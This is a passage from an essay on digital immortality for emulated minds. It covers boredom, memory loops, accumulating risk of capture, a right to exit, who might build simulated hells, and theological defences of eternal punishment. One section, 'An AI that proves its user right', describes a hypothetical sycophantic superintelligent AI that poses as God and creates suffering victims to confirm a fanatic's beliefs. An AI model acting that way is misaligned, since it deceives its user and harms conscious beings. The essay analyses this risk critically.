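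The third step can hold even if the later woman is the same person, because her future could still mean nothing to her now. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler noticed that the argument isn't really about infinity, because a limited stock of desires would run out in a finite time. Williams needs a limit only on the desires that one particular self could have, even if the desires that anybody could have are unlimited.

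### Pleasures that don't wear out

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures exhaust themselves. If you climb a mountain only to prove that you can, you have no reason to climb it again. But people go back to good food, music, sex and prayer all their lives, and Fischer saw no reason why they should ever stop, provided they space these pleasures out.

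According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom (2024) similarly suggests in *Deep Utopia* that even if profound truths run out, "you can always put another kettle on". Your 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

Williams could answer that wanting tea is a conditional desire, because nobody stays alive for the tea. Fischer has to say that looking forward to ordinary pleasures can be a reason to live. For many people it plainly is, especially when the pleasure is dinner with someone they love. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has lived long enough to test whether these pleasures last. Someone who walks every day for 80 years takes about 29,000 walks, but a million years would contain 365 million. It is hard to know whether a person who still enjoyed walking after 80 years would enjoy it for that long.

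Fischer also argues that people who expect boredom wrongly picture life as a library with a fixed number of books. Writers produce new novels, new people become friends, and new diseases need cures. The last example applies less to an emulation in Bostrom's "solved world", where technology has made human work unnecessary. The woman could not spend her centuries there curing cancer, but she could still read new novels and make new friends.

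Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom, or boredom with a particular thing, from habitual boredom, which spreads over a person's whole life. Repetition easily explains why somebody tires of one song, but less easily why she would tire of everything, since she could put on a different song or go for a swim. They conclude that Williams gave no persuasive argument that an immortal must end up bored.

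Williams may only have shown what he himself would find boring. Greene quotes Thomas Nagel, who could not imagine becoming bored with life and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side of this debate has firm grounds for its claims.

### Changing slowly

Greene thinks forgetting can solve the problem. You can enjoy a restaurant as if for the first time once you have forgotten your earlier visit, so a life feels repetitive only to someone who remembers the repetitions. Williams had imagined immortals who forget nothing. Greene sees no reason why living longer should improve anyone's memory, and suggests spacing near-identical experiences at least a few hundred years apart.

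Williams had already rejected a series of separate lives with a memory wipe between them, because a person has little stake in a life that begins after a wipe. Greene's immortal forgets gradually and always remembers the recent past clearly. Overlapping memories therefore link each century to the next, which is enough for survival on many psychological views of identity.

If the woman of 1900 came back to be with her son, though, a year in which she has forgotten him may not be what she wants. She could ask the operator to keep a few memories fresh and let the rest fade. This would help, but the more of her old life she remembered, the more repetition she would notice.

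But Williams's demand looks too strict when applied to an ordinary life. A girl of seven may want nothing except a pony. At seventy she will share few of the girl's aims, yet everyone would still think the girl had lost something if she died at forty. It was enough that at each age she cared about the next few years. If that pattern can continue, the woman of 1900 may never have a reason to stop, even if she has no reason today to want the millionth year in particular.

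A sudden change is more worrying, and an operator can rebuild an emulation's mind in an afternoon. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) quotes a passage from the novel *Permutation City* in which a woman thinks about a man who has rebuilt his own mind and wonders where the line falls between self-transformation and "death itself".

### Does value need a deadline?

In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler argues that people need to die to value anything. He says that we value health and safety because we can lose them, that our decisions matter because time is short, and that life gets its shape partly from stages such as childhood and old age. Someone who could never die would have no use for ideas like risk and loss, so the things she seemed to care about would not have the value they have for us.

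Niko Kolodny answered that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, although they hardly understand that they will die. Immortals would also run short of things other than life. A father who wants to see his daughter's first steps has to be there when she takes them, however long they both live. Greene adds that an immortal could devote herself to helping mortals, whose time is short.

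Endless time creates a puzzle about choice. Suppose a bottle of wine improves by 1 percent a year. An immortal who cares equally about all future years should always wait another year, so she never drinks it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Greene proposes that immortals should prefer enjoying things sooner, as people already do. If the immortal counts each year's delay as a 2 percent loss, she should drink the wine now.

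Scheffler's argument also has trouble explaining why pain would be bad for immortals. If living for ever removed the value of health, it should also stop agony from being bad. An immortal woman whose hand is on fire would still have every reason to want the pain to stop. Scheffler doubts that we can simply assume immortals would feel pleasure and pain, but an emulation of a human brain presumably would, if emulations feel anything, because it reproduces a brain that does.

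According to IEET, Scheffler's argument is about a life that cannot end, not one that merely might continue. Somebody can always delete an emulation, so his argument doesn't apply directly to the woman. She may still put off visiting her friends if she expects to live another million years.

### Editing out boredom

A digital mind could remove its boredom instead of waiting for it to pass. The forum post *Utopic Nightmares* suggests that future people might edit out boredom or choose when to feel it. Greene argues that if boredom depends on the physical state of the brain, technology could in principle adjust that state. Doctors already treat depression by altering the brain, and we still regard a patient who recovers as the same person.

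Whether the edit solves the problem depends on why the woman is bored. If she still has friends, projects and pleasures but can't enjoy them, her boredom is an illness and the edit cures it. If she has used up everything she cares about, her boredom is a fitting response to her situation, and the edit removes the feeling without changing the situation.

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) takes the idea much further. Peer, a Copy (an emulation living in a virtual world), has a program that gives him new passions at random. While his passion for woodwork lasts, he happily makes tens of thousands of table legs. He is never bored for long, and he chose the arrangement himself. But the program keeps him interested by changing what he wants, so Williams could say that Peer has merely chosen the other half of the dilemma.

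The post *Against Against Boredom* argues on moral grounds against eliminating boredom, using a toy theory about an agent that learns about the world through its sensors. Without boredom, such an agent might look at one pleasant thing forever and never discover what else there is.

According to *Book Review*, Bostrom isn't sure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of possible art. If she did, she could make a milder edit, slightly changing what she found interesting and learning to notice finer differences. He compares such a life to a kaleidoscope, which makes endlessly varied patterns under fixed rules. The reviewer is less optimistic and thinks sport, for example, might become dull once everybody could predict the results. The reviewer suggests people might want to spend a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of their real lives.

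Erasing memories can restore some pleasures. If the woman forgets a favourite novel, its ending can surprise her again, and she can enjoy it just as much. But she may also lose what she learned. If she forgets that a friend once betrayed her, she may trust him again. She also can't tell how often she has forgotten. She might have woken in the sunlit bedroom ten thousand times, each time believing it was her first morning there.

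### A finite mind has to repeat itself

Williams's argument depends on claims about human character, but a digital life also has a mathematical limit. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n possible states. If each state determines the next and nothing enters from outside, the machine must return to an earlier state within 2^n steps and then repeat the same sequence for ever.

A three-bit machine, for instance, has eight states. It might go through states 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and then return to 3. It would then repeat 3, 4 and 5 forever, never returning to 1 or 2 or reaching 6, 7 or 8.

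The n bits have to cover the woman's entire world, including her house, her neighbours and the calendar on her wall. With Turchin's figure of 8 × 10^15 bits for a single mind, the number of possible states already has about 2.4 million billion digits, while the number of seconds since the Big Bang has 18. But a loop could start long before the machine had gone through every state. If the machine's rule were effectively random, a 40-bit machine, with about a trillion states, would typically repeat after roughly a million steps.

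The woman wouldn't notice the loop, because when the machine returns to an earlier state, her memories do too. She can't remember the previous repetitions, so she can't grow more tired with each one. Her boredom could keep growing for ever only if she kept adding to her memory. But if she was bored or in pain when the loop began, she would be bored or in pain each time it repeated.

Letters from outside, or truly random events, could break the loop. Her mind would still have to return to some earlier states, but different things could happen next. More memory would also help, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible states. The machine would have to keep growing for ever to avoid repetition, though it could grow very slowly.

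Egan's Copies get this kind of growth by moving into an imaginary computer that expands without end. A civilisation in our universe probably couldn't build one, because the universe's accelerating expansion limits the civilisation to a finite amount of matter. Growth also brings back Williams's dilemma if the new memory goes into the woman's mind and gradually makes her unrecognisable. Adding the memory to her library instead would let her read new books while staying much as she is.

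### The danger adds up

Long before her world had to repeat, the woman would face a more practical problem. Every year brings some chance that a cruel operator will get control of her. If that chance is p each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of its happening at least once in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t

| Years | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
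| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 63% |

A safer world delays the danger, but as long as the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, the total chance approaches 100 percent over endless time. For the total to stay low, the yearly risk has to keep falling. If it were one in a million for the first thousand years and halved every thousand years after that, the total chance would stay below 0.2 percent for ever. But after 100,000 years the yearly risk would have to be less than one in 10^36, and it is hard to see how anybody could be that sure of a machine and the people who run it.

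The independence assumption may be wrong. Perhaps a civilisation either learns to protect emulations permanently or never does. If there is a 50 percent chance that it learns this at the start, half of the possible futures contain no further risk, and the overall risk can't rise above 50 percent.

The length of each captivity also matters. If the woman has a million free years on average between captures, and each capture lasts a century, she spends about one year in 10,000 as a captive, which is terrible but leaves most of her life free. If a captor can make his control permanent, she never gets free after the first capture. Farnell also quotes a line from another of Egan's stories, "Anything's bearable—so long as it's finite," which would offer no comfort to a captive with no prospect of release.

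Ordinary mortality limits the danger of capture. The longevity researcher Steven Austad calculated in 2010 that a person immune to ageing and disease would live 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. If her risk of capture were one in a million each year, she would have only about a 0.6 percent chance of being captured before an accident killed her. Backups would let her survive such accidents, but they would also remove this limit on her exposure to capture.

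### A right to leave

The New Statesman article *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) describes an irreversible elixir that makes suicide impossible. Elina Makropulos was in a better position, because she could refuse the next dose of hers. An emulated person could have a similar choice if the law gave them a right to end their existence and the operator built in a way to do so.

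This would answer much of Williams's argument. Gorman defends a weaker version, which allows that some people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever but holds that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is a strong reason not to take an irreversible elixir. But someone who can leave doesn't have to make that bet, because she can try another century and stop if she has had enough.

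The right to end her life does less to answer Scheffler. Her life could then end, but if she never intends to end it, she still has no deadline. The right also needs protection against edits to her mind. An operator who removes her boredom may remove the feeling that would have made her realize it was time to leave, so she should decide beforehand which of her feelings nobody may edit.

In a closed deterministic world, a right to leave can free a person from a loop only if she uses it the first time through. If she doesn't, she will make the same choices on every repetition. An independent visitor who could ask whether she wanted to continue would be a better safeguard, because the visit would introduce something new.

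A way out that works instantly would also be dangerous, because over thousands of years even a contented person may have a few nights when she wants to die. If she had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of impulsively choosing to die when she would have changed her mind by morning, she would survive for about a thousand years on average. A waiting period would prevent many such deaths. It would have to be measured in time as she experiences it, because the operator can speed her up or slow her down.

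Egan's novel shows how easily an operator could override the right to end one's own existence. In the novel, the law requires every Copy to have a "bale-out" function for this purpose. According to SuperSummary's *Permutation City*, Paul Durham's fifth Copy wakes to find that the original Durham has sabotaged the function because he thinks the previous four Copies lacked the resolve to continue. The new Copy is furious but trapped, and he ends up working with Durham.

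An operator can defeat the right to leave without disabling the exit. If the woman ends her existence on Friday, the operator can restart her from Thursday's backup, and she won't remember deciding to leave. The operator can repeat this whenever she decides to leave, and each time she may think she is making the choice for the first time.

To make her decision final, somebody would have to delete all her backups or make them unusable. An independent guardian could encrypt the backups, hold the key and destroy it when she leaves. She couldn't safely keep the key in her own memory, since the operator could read it there. But the guardian could lose the key by accident, so encryption would make her backups less reliable. If another copy of her is already running, it should make its own choice, because it may want to live.

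None of this protects her from a captor who made a secret, unencrypted copy before the guardian arrived. A right to leave works well against tedium under an honest operator, who has no reason to stop her, but a captor who wants her to suffer would have good reason to keep her from leaving.

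## Who would want to build a simulated hell?

Someone who builds a simulated hell, a virtual environment made so that conscious minds will suffer in it, has to value the suffering itself or something he thinks it achieves. To hold the woman of 1900 in pain for a million years, he has to keep a computer running all that time, and he can't expect much in return. A kidnapper, by contrast, lets his victim go once he has the ransom, and a company that overworks its emulations at least gets the work.

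Althaus, Harris and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that they originally found such scenarios extremely far-fetched, but that the answers to a survey they ran made them less sure.

### What people say they want

The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Participants rated three statements on a scale from 1 to 7:

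- **Create hell:** if there is no hell, or if it ever stops existing, we should make one in which all evil people suffer extremely for ever.
- **Would create:** I would set up a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain for ever, if I could.
- **Want system:** the world should have a system like that.

Because it's easy to agree with one angry statement, the researchers also asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, with 11 possible answers from "not at all" to "forever". They then asked what proportion of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. The researchers called participants "consistent and concerning" only if they rated a statement 5 or higher, chose "forever" and put the proportion at 1 percent or more.

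| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the whole sample said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7 percent, or more than 500 million of the people now alive.

There is good reason to doubt the percentages, which describe only 1,084 people because the researchers excluded nearly two thirds of the sample. They removed anyone who failed an attention check, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible age or gave contradictory answers, such as saying that 80 percent of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60 percent deserves eternal agony. In Pakistan, only 13 percent of participants passed these checks.

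When critics suggested that careless answers might remain, the researchers replied that the main figures held even when they included everyone they had excluded. A more strictly screened sample of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less retributive results. Random clicking can't explain the figures either, because only about 4 percent of people answering at random would both agree that we should create hell (a 3 in 7 chance) and choose "forever" (a 1 in 11 chance).

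Attentive people can still give answers that they don't mean. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed with creating hell, but only 25 percent also chose "forever", and only 10.5 percent passed all three tests. The researchers suspect that some participants used the question mainly to express disapproval of evil people. Others may have wanted hell only as a deterrent. The questions may have meant slightly different things in different languages, despite professional translation. People who take online surveys for money also aren't typical of their countries. On one recruitment site, 39 percent of the American participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent on another site that was closer to national surveys.

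So the survey doesn't show that a tenth of Americans would build a hell. Most of that tenth would surely hesitate if they had to listen to the screams. But Althaus and colleagues point out that powerful AI could spare them that, because ordering it to build a hell might be as quick and abstract as ticking a box. In the same way, the crew that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima killed people they probably couldn't have killed by hand.

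In the survey, wanting to create hell correlated with sadism at 0.25 and with several signs of fanaticism at 0.26 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The strongest link was with wanting society to enforce one's own core principles whether or not other people agree. These links are modest. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between people, so plenty of those who agreed must have been no crueller than average. They weren't necessarily religious either, since China has an atheist or agnostic majority and scored higher than the United States.

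### What the religions teach

Christianity and Islam together have about 4.4 billion followers, and hell is central to both. Jesus describes it repeatedly in the Gospels. The Quran has at least 92 significant passages about hell, compared with 62 about paradise. In one of them, God replaces the skin of the damned whenever it burns away, so that they keep feeling the punishment. In two hadiths, or reports of what Muhammad said, he says that 100 or 1,000 people will go to hell for each one who goes to paradise, though in the second he reassures his companions that nearly all of the damned will come from the hostile peoples Gog and Magog.

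Some Christian theologians thought the saved would watch the damned suffer. Althaus quotes several of them in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. Thomas Aquinas wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked", but he explained that they would rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, not in the pain itself. The American preacher Jonathan Edwards thought the sight of hell would increase the happiness of the saints forever. His pupil Samuel Hopkins worried that heaven would lose much of its light if hell's fire went out.

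Read literally, these passages could serve as a specification for a place of endless physical torment that holds most of humanity, but none of them contains an instruction to build one. Orthodox Christianity and Islam both teach that God made hell and that only God may judge who goes there, so anyone who built one would be usurping God's place. Althaus and colleagues agree that most believers would immediately recognise this as blasphemy, and they know of no serious theologian who has proposed a technological hell.

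Many believers also reject the idea of eternal torment. Christian universalists hold that God will eventually save everybody, and annihilationists hold that the unsaved cease to exist. Both views are popular among ordinary Christians and have support from scholars in many denominations. In Islam, the Sufi tradition emphasises God's mercy over retribution. Hinduism and Buddhism describe a place of torment called Naraka, but people leave it once they have worked off their bad karma.

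Even churches that still believe in hell often describe one that nobody could build. The European Academy of Religion and Society's *Fire and brimstone* reports that Catholics define hell as a person's final exclusion of himself from God, and Orthodox Christians as the way an unrepentant heart experiences the sight of Christ. A computer could simulate a lake of fire, but not either of these, because both depend on a relationship with God. Judaism has no single doctrine of the afterlife and gives hell only a minor place.

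In Britain, belief in hell is more common among younger people than older people. The same article reports research from King's College London in which 32 percent of people under 40 believed in hell, compared with 18 percent of those aged 59 to 77. Many of the younger believers have little to do with organised religion, so they may never have heard a preacher say that judgement belongs to God.

### Making scripture come true

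Fedorov gave human beings the task of resurrecting the dead, which most Christians leave to God. A harsher believer could argue that if people may do this on God's behalf, they may also carry out the sentences of the Last Judgement.

People have tried to fulfil prophecies before. The jihadist group ISIS wasted resources defending Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a hadith names it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. Some Christian Zionists support the expansion of Israel, hoping to bring on the end times. Yigal Amir, who murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so in part to make predictions in the Torah come true. Althaus and colleagues suggest that a fanatic with advanced AI might likewise regard building hell as an act of faith.

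Religious believers have less reason to build a hell than to fight in a prophesied battle. The battle needs human soldiers, so a believer who joins it can think he is helping to fulfill the prophecy. The doctrine of hell doesn't call for a human builder. Scripture says that God made hell, and a simulated copy wouldn't make that any truer. Someone with complete faith also has no reason to build one, since he thinks the wicked are already going to the real hell. The likeliest religious builder is therefore someone with doubts, who suspects that God may not punish the wicked and can't bear the thought. He might also believe that God acts through him, in which case he could see almost any project as God's own.

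A fanatic who wanted to punish sinners would face a practical problem, because most of them are dead. To put a medieval heretic in his hell, he would have to bring the heretic back by one of the methods a kind operator would use, with the same gaps in the evidence. If the result only resembled the heretic, he would be torturing a stranger. This ought to trouble him if he cares about justice, but he may be certain that he has the right man.

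### An AI that proves its user right

A hell could also appear without anyone asking for one. Language models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, partly because the people who rate their answers during training reward it. Althaus and colleagues imagine an extremely sycophantic superintelligent AI whose user is a religious fanatic who expects to see paradise and hell. The AI rearranges the world until he appears to be right, instead of telling him that he may be mistaken. It may also pose as God. Because his scriptures say that the saved can see the damned, the AI provides damned people for him to see.

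Turchin's plan is to wake revived people in the afterlife they expected and give them an explanation later. This would require an AI to simulate a religious afterlife for their benefit. A fanatic's AI would simulate one too, but without the kind intent or the later explanation.

But an AI that only has to satisfy its user doesn't need conscious victims. It could show him mindless characters who scream on cue, and he would be just as content. An AI would create conscious victims only if its goal were to make the scripture true, whatever its user believed, or if convincing characters were too hard to build without making them conscious. The second possibility is serious because a user who spent centuries in paradise might often visit the damned and talk to them.

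Designers could try to prevent all this by making an AI do what its user would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would help with a fanatic. They imagine the leader of a theocratic state in 2040, who has had thousands of people tortured and executed and now controls a superintelligent AI. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, which he has never shown any wish to hear. If the AI asked him to describe his better self, he might describe someone more devout and less willing to compromise.

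The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once hoped that terrorists capable of building such an AI would also have enough humility to give it broader goals than their own commandments. That might be true of terrorists who solved the problem themselves, but others could steal the technology without learning humility. Althaus and colleagues suggest, however, that a fanatic who is sure he is right might agree to let the AI learn more, because he would expect the truth to confirm his beliefs.

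### Hells without God

Secular governments have already tortured people on an industrial scale in the name of a race, a class or a party, as in the Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag, Mao's labour camps and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng. They usually had some further purpose, such as frightening the population or extracting confessions. Stalin's police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they admitted to invented treason, and then shot them. A regime that shoots its prisoners after they confess doesn't obviously want them to suffer for ever.

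Althaus and colleagues answer that the cruelty often went beyond what those purposes required, which suggests that the torturers also thought their victims deserved it. This fits retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people hold a mild form of this view, but they apply it to a small number of criminals and want the punishment to end. A fanatical ideology can remove both limits by teaching that the enemy is numerous and beyond redemption.

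Competition within a movement can make this worse. During the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution, members proved their loyalty by demanding harsher measures than their colleagues did. If such a movement could punish people for ever, anyone who proposed merely executing them might look like a traitor. He could then become the next prisoner, because a movement that depends on punishing enemies has to keep finding new ones.

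Gentle people have these feelings too. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy in which Hitler lies paralysed, blind and deaf while a cancer makes every moment feel like an eternity in hell. Sapolsky says he would never want to act on it, and his study of the brain has made him sceptical of punishment altogether. Someone without his scruples could have the same fantasy and see nothing wrong with it.

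Sadists have the simplest motive, since they enjoy other people's pain. Some are ashamed of this and would change if they could, but Althaus notes that others regard empathy as a weakness. A selfish sadist is still probably less dangerous than a fanatic. His desire for suffering has limits, and other people could bribe him with something else he enjoys. He might even settle for characters that feel nothing, if they imitated pain convincingly. A fanatic thinks inflicting suffering is a moral duty, so he will refuse the bribe and want to cause as much as he can. The worst case is a cruel leader who finds an ideology that excuses his sadism and brings him millions of devoted followers.

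One reader of the article objected that fanaticism is the wrong thing to worry about. The Mongols slaughtered whole cities to build an empire, without any hatred of evil, so a world without fanatics could still produce another Genghis Khan. This is a strong point about massacres. But Althaus and colleagues reply that a conqueror has no use for his victims' suffering once they have surrendered or died, and that seems right about hells in particular.

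### *Surface Detail*

The fullest fictional treatment of the subject is Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010). Many of its civilisations can record minds and run them in virtual worlds, and some have built the hells their religions always described. Prin and Chay, a couple from a species called the Pavuleans, smuggle themselves into their own people's hell to prove it exists. Only Prin gets out. He wants to testify in public, but a politician who thinks society needs its hell presses him to keep quiet.

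Other civilisations want to abolish the hells. Both sides agree to settle the dispute with a simulated war, but when the abolitionists begin to lose, they cheat and carry the war into the physical world. The Culture, the powerful and benevolent society at the centre of Banks's series, detests the hells but has officially stayed out of the fighting. The computers that run many of the hells are hidden on the estate of Joiler Veppers, a businessman who took them on for profit.

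Althaus and colleagues warn that the book makes many implausible assumptions, but they find some of its religious, political and economic motives not completely implausible. The book's most useful idea is that these motives can belong to different people. Veppers, for example, has no quarrel with anyone in the hells. A believer who wants a hell can pay a host who only wants money, under the protection of politicians who only want order, and none of them has to be monstrous in every respect. Real atrocities have usually happened this way too, with clerks and contractors doing most of the work.

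### From a wish to a machine

Millions of people may already wish for a hell, but nobody can build a simulated one because conscious emulations don't exist. If they ever do, building a hell will require no further inventions, since an operator who can run a revived person in a pleasant simulation can also make that simulation painful.

The builder also needs power. In the past, anyone who wanted to torture thousands of people first had to win control of a state, which meant persuading soldiers, police and officials to help. An AI that reliably obeys its owner could replace all of them. The blogger tetraspace argues in *Alignment to Evil* that an organisation able to build an obedient superintelligence will also be able to choose its goals, and nothing guarantees that the choice will reflect the common good. This danger remains even if AI never escapes human control, which is the risk researchers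 usually describe.

Finally, other people would have to fail to stop someone like Veppers, as they often fail to stop ordinary cruelty. North Korea has a national income of only about $30 billion, yet it can run prison camps because other countries respect its borders and fear its weapons. Outsiders would have even less reason to rescue people on a computer, since many would doubt that the prisoners could feel anything. Veppers could defend himself to a parliament by citing John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

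### Would such people stay on the margins?

There are good reasons to expect that fanatics would be at a disadvantage. Althaus and colleagues count only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly having fanatical governments, and together these countries have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its income. The leading AI companies are in the United States. Fanatics also make poor allies, since they tend to hate one another as well as moderates, and their dogmas make them lose talented people. The Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics" and drove out many of the scientists who then worked for their enemies.

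The difficulty of controlling AI may also offer some protection. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that it makes astronomical suffering very unlikely. To get a perfect world from an AI, its makers would have to specify many thousands of bits of human preference, which nobody knows how to do, and the post treats a request for hell as the mirror image of that request. Builders who can't specify an AI's goals precisely will get neither. This offers some reassurance about fanatics who act before anyone solves the problem, but none afterwards, because the solution will work for anyone who can steal it. A hell may also be much easier to specify than a utopia, since a good society has to get many things right at once, while a torturer needs only a conscious prisoner and a reliable way to hurt him.

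Fanatics have advantages of their own. Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution took power by force, with followers willing to die for them. Fanatics use methods their opponents won't consider, and they may be more patient than politicians who face an election every four years. New movements can also grow quickly. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded.

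Fanatics wouldn't need to win outright. Althaus and colleagues worry that fanatics who held only 1 percent of the reachable universe could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale. The researchers think that victory for one side is less certain than people assume, and cite forecasters on the website Metaculus who in January 2026 gave a 74 percent chance that several powers would share control of transformative AI. A fanatical state might then survive as North Korea has, especially if defending territory in space proves much easier than attacking it. The state could use AI surveillance to crush any revolt, and a ruler who became an emulation might never die.

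Even 1 percent is far more than they would need. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10^26 watts, and a human brain uses about 20. If an emulation were a million times less efficient and needed 20 million watts, one star like the Sun could power 2 × 10^19 emulations. A thousandth of its light could power more than two million emulations for every person now alive. The size of the fanatics' territory would therefore hardly limit the number of their victims, whereas today it is reassuring that they control so little, because their prisons can hold only so many people.

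The rules for dividing up the future therefore matter a great deal. In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill suggested giving each of ten billion people an equal part of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. He has since become more pessimistic about the idea. If one owner in 100,000 built a hell, a far smaller share than the survey found on any of its questions, there would be 100,000 hells. If people instead made such decisions together by vote, this minority would always be outvoted.

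Althaus and colleagues therefore want any future constitution to ban deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on a sentient being against its will, everywhere. They don't want to strip fanatics of all power, because trying could start the kind of war that makes cruelty more likely. The ban would let fanatics keep their territory and scriptures. To enforce it, inspectors would still need to look inside the computers, because an operator could edit what the prisoners told them.

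## Could a simulated hell be justified as punishment or deterrence?

A fanatic who wanted to defend his simulated hell against the ban that Althaus and colleagues propose could cite some of the most respected Christian thinkers, who argued that God can justly punish people forever. Their arguments were about God, but if any of them also applied to a human operator, running a simulated hell might be just.

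### Offending an infinite being

In *Cur Deus Homo*, the medieval theologian Anselm tells his pupil Boso that he has not yet grasped how heavy a burden sin is. His example is a single look in a direction God has forbidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, Anselm thought nobody could make up for that look, even if it had seemed the only way to save all of creation. On this view, God is infinitely great, so the smallest offence against him is infinitely serious, and no finite amount of suffering can atone for it.

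Jonathan Edwards reached the same conclusion by arguing, in *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners*, that a crime is worse the more strongly we were obliged not to commit it. He thought we owe God unlimited love and obedience, so any disobedience is infinitely bad, however trivial it is in other ways. He compares disobedience to an object of infinite length, which has infinite volume if it has any width and thickness at all.

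Many people who believe in retribution reject Anselm's view because they think guilt also depends on what the offender knew and could control. If a man insults a stranger on a train, the insult doesn't become a thousand times worse because the stranger turns out to be a great surgeon. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams asked how anything a finite person does in ignorance and confusion could deserve an infinite penalty. Anselm's view also makes it hard to punish lesser crimes less severely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his God to a king who executes jaywalkers as well as murderers. Thomas Aquinas answered that all the damned suffer for the same length of time but worse sinners suffer more intensely. Even so, people guilty of minor offenses would still suffer forever.

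Even if Anselm and Edwards were right, their argument wouldn't justify a human in building a simulated hell. Most of the people the builder wants to punish have wronged other human beings, who are finite. Edwards says that when one man sins against another, the judge inflicts a finite punishment, "such as finite judges can inflict".

The builder could not justify the simulation as collecting the debt that sinners owe to God if his computer eventually ran out of energy, as it probably will. By Anselm's own reasoning, prisoners who had served a million years of an infinite sentence would be no closer to settling that debt, because the remaining sentence would still be infinite.

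Unless the victim is infinite, even the strictest retribution comes to an end. Suppose a dictator caused 20 million deaths, and each victim lost 50 years of life. A judge who demanded a year for a year would sentence him to a billion years, which is appalling but finite.

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the God of this tradition was the wrongdoer. In *Divine Evil*, an essay published after his death, he complained that many compassionate Christians "knowingly worship the perpetrator". *The Justice and Goodness of Hell* (2011), which defends Aquinas's view, distinguishes two objections in Lewis. The first is that eternal punishment is unjust, and the second is that even if it were just, God would be a monster because he chose to create people who could deserve it.

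The charge of monstrousness is even harder for a human builder to answer, because a murderer who died in 1950 feels nothing and the builder has to bring him back to hurt him. A retributivist could say that the murderer escaped justice by dying, like a criminal who fled abroad, and that revival is a kind of extradition. Even then, the revived person would have to be the same person who committed the murder.

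### Sinners who never stop

New Advent's *Question 99. God's mercy and justice towards the damned* also gives Aquinas's argument that human courts don't match the length of a punishment to the length of the crime. A city may banish a man for life over something he did in an hour, and his exile ends only because he dies. Aquinas concludes that someone who cuts himself off from God's city can justly be kept out forever.

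This argument also applies fairly well to human beings. A society of emulations might have good reason to exile a dangerous member permanently, but exile only requires him to live elsewhere, which he could do in comfort.

Aquinas also quotes Pope Gregory the Great, who held that the wicked would go on sinning for ever if death did not stop them. Aquinas adds that guilt lasts for ever, because the dead can no longer receive the grace that would remove it. An operator could test both claims, at least for revived people. A murderer given another 200 years of ordinary life might come to regret what he did. An operator who refused him that chance would be punishing him for crimes that the operator only guessed he would commit.

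Perhaps prisoners would keep committing offences in hell, and so lengthen their sentences. Suppose a man is sentenced to ten years, and for every year he serves, he commits offences that add six months. He will serve 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years. In general, if each year served adds r years, a sentence of S years becomes S / (1 − r), and it never ends if r is 1 or more. A man in constant agony might curse and attack his captors often enough to keep r above 1, but the captors would have provoked him, and they could lower r by treating him better.

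### Doors locked on the inside

Many modern Christians say that hell is a separation from God that the damned choose for themselves. The writer C. S. Lewis believed that "the doors of hell are locked on the inside."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a dilemma for the view that the damned freely choose separation from God. If a person fully understands that union with God is bliss and separation is horror, choosing separation is too irrational to count as a free choice. If she doesn't understand this, she is rejecting a mistaken idea of God, and God can keep correcting it. The philosopher Jerry Walls replies that the damned deceive themselves, and that God can't remove their illusions by force without taking away their freedom.

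John Kronen and Eric Reitan argue that hell would empty if people always had another opportunity to leave. If each person had a 50% chance of leaving at every opportunity, on average fewer than one person in eight billion would remain after 33 opportunities. The calculation fails if people become steadily more stubborn, because their chance of leaving could shrink so fast that some never leave.

To defend a simulated hell on the grounds that its prisoners choose to stay, a human builder would have to give each of them an exit, explain it honestly and not tamper with their minds. The result might be a bleak place full of resentful people, but it would hardly be a hell, because nobody would have built it to make them suffer.

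### Where would the line go?

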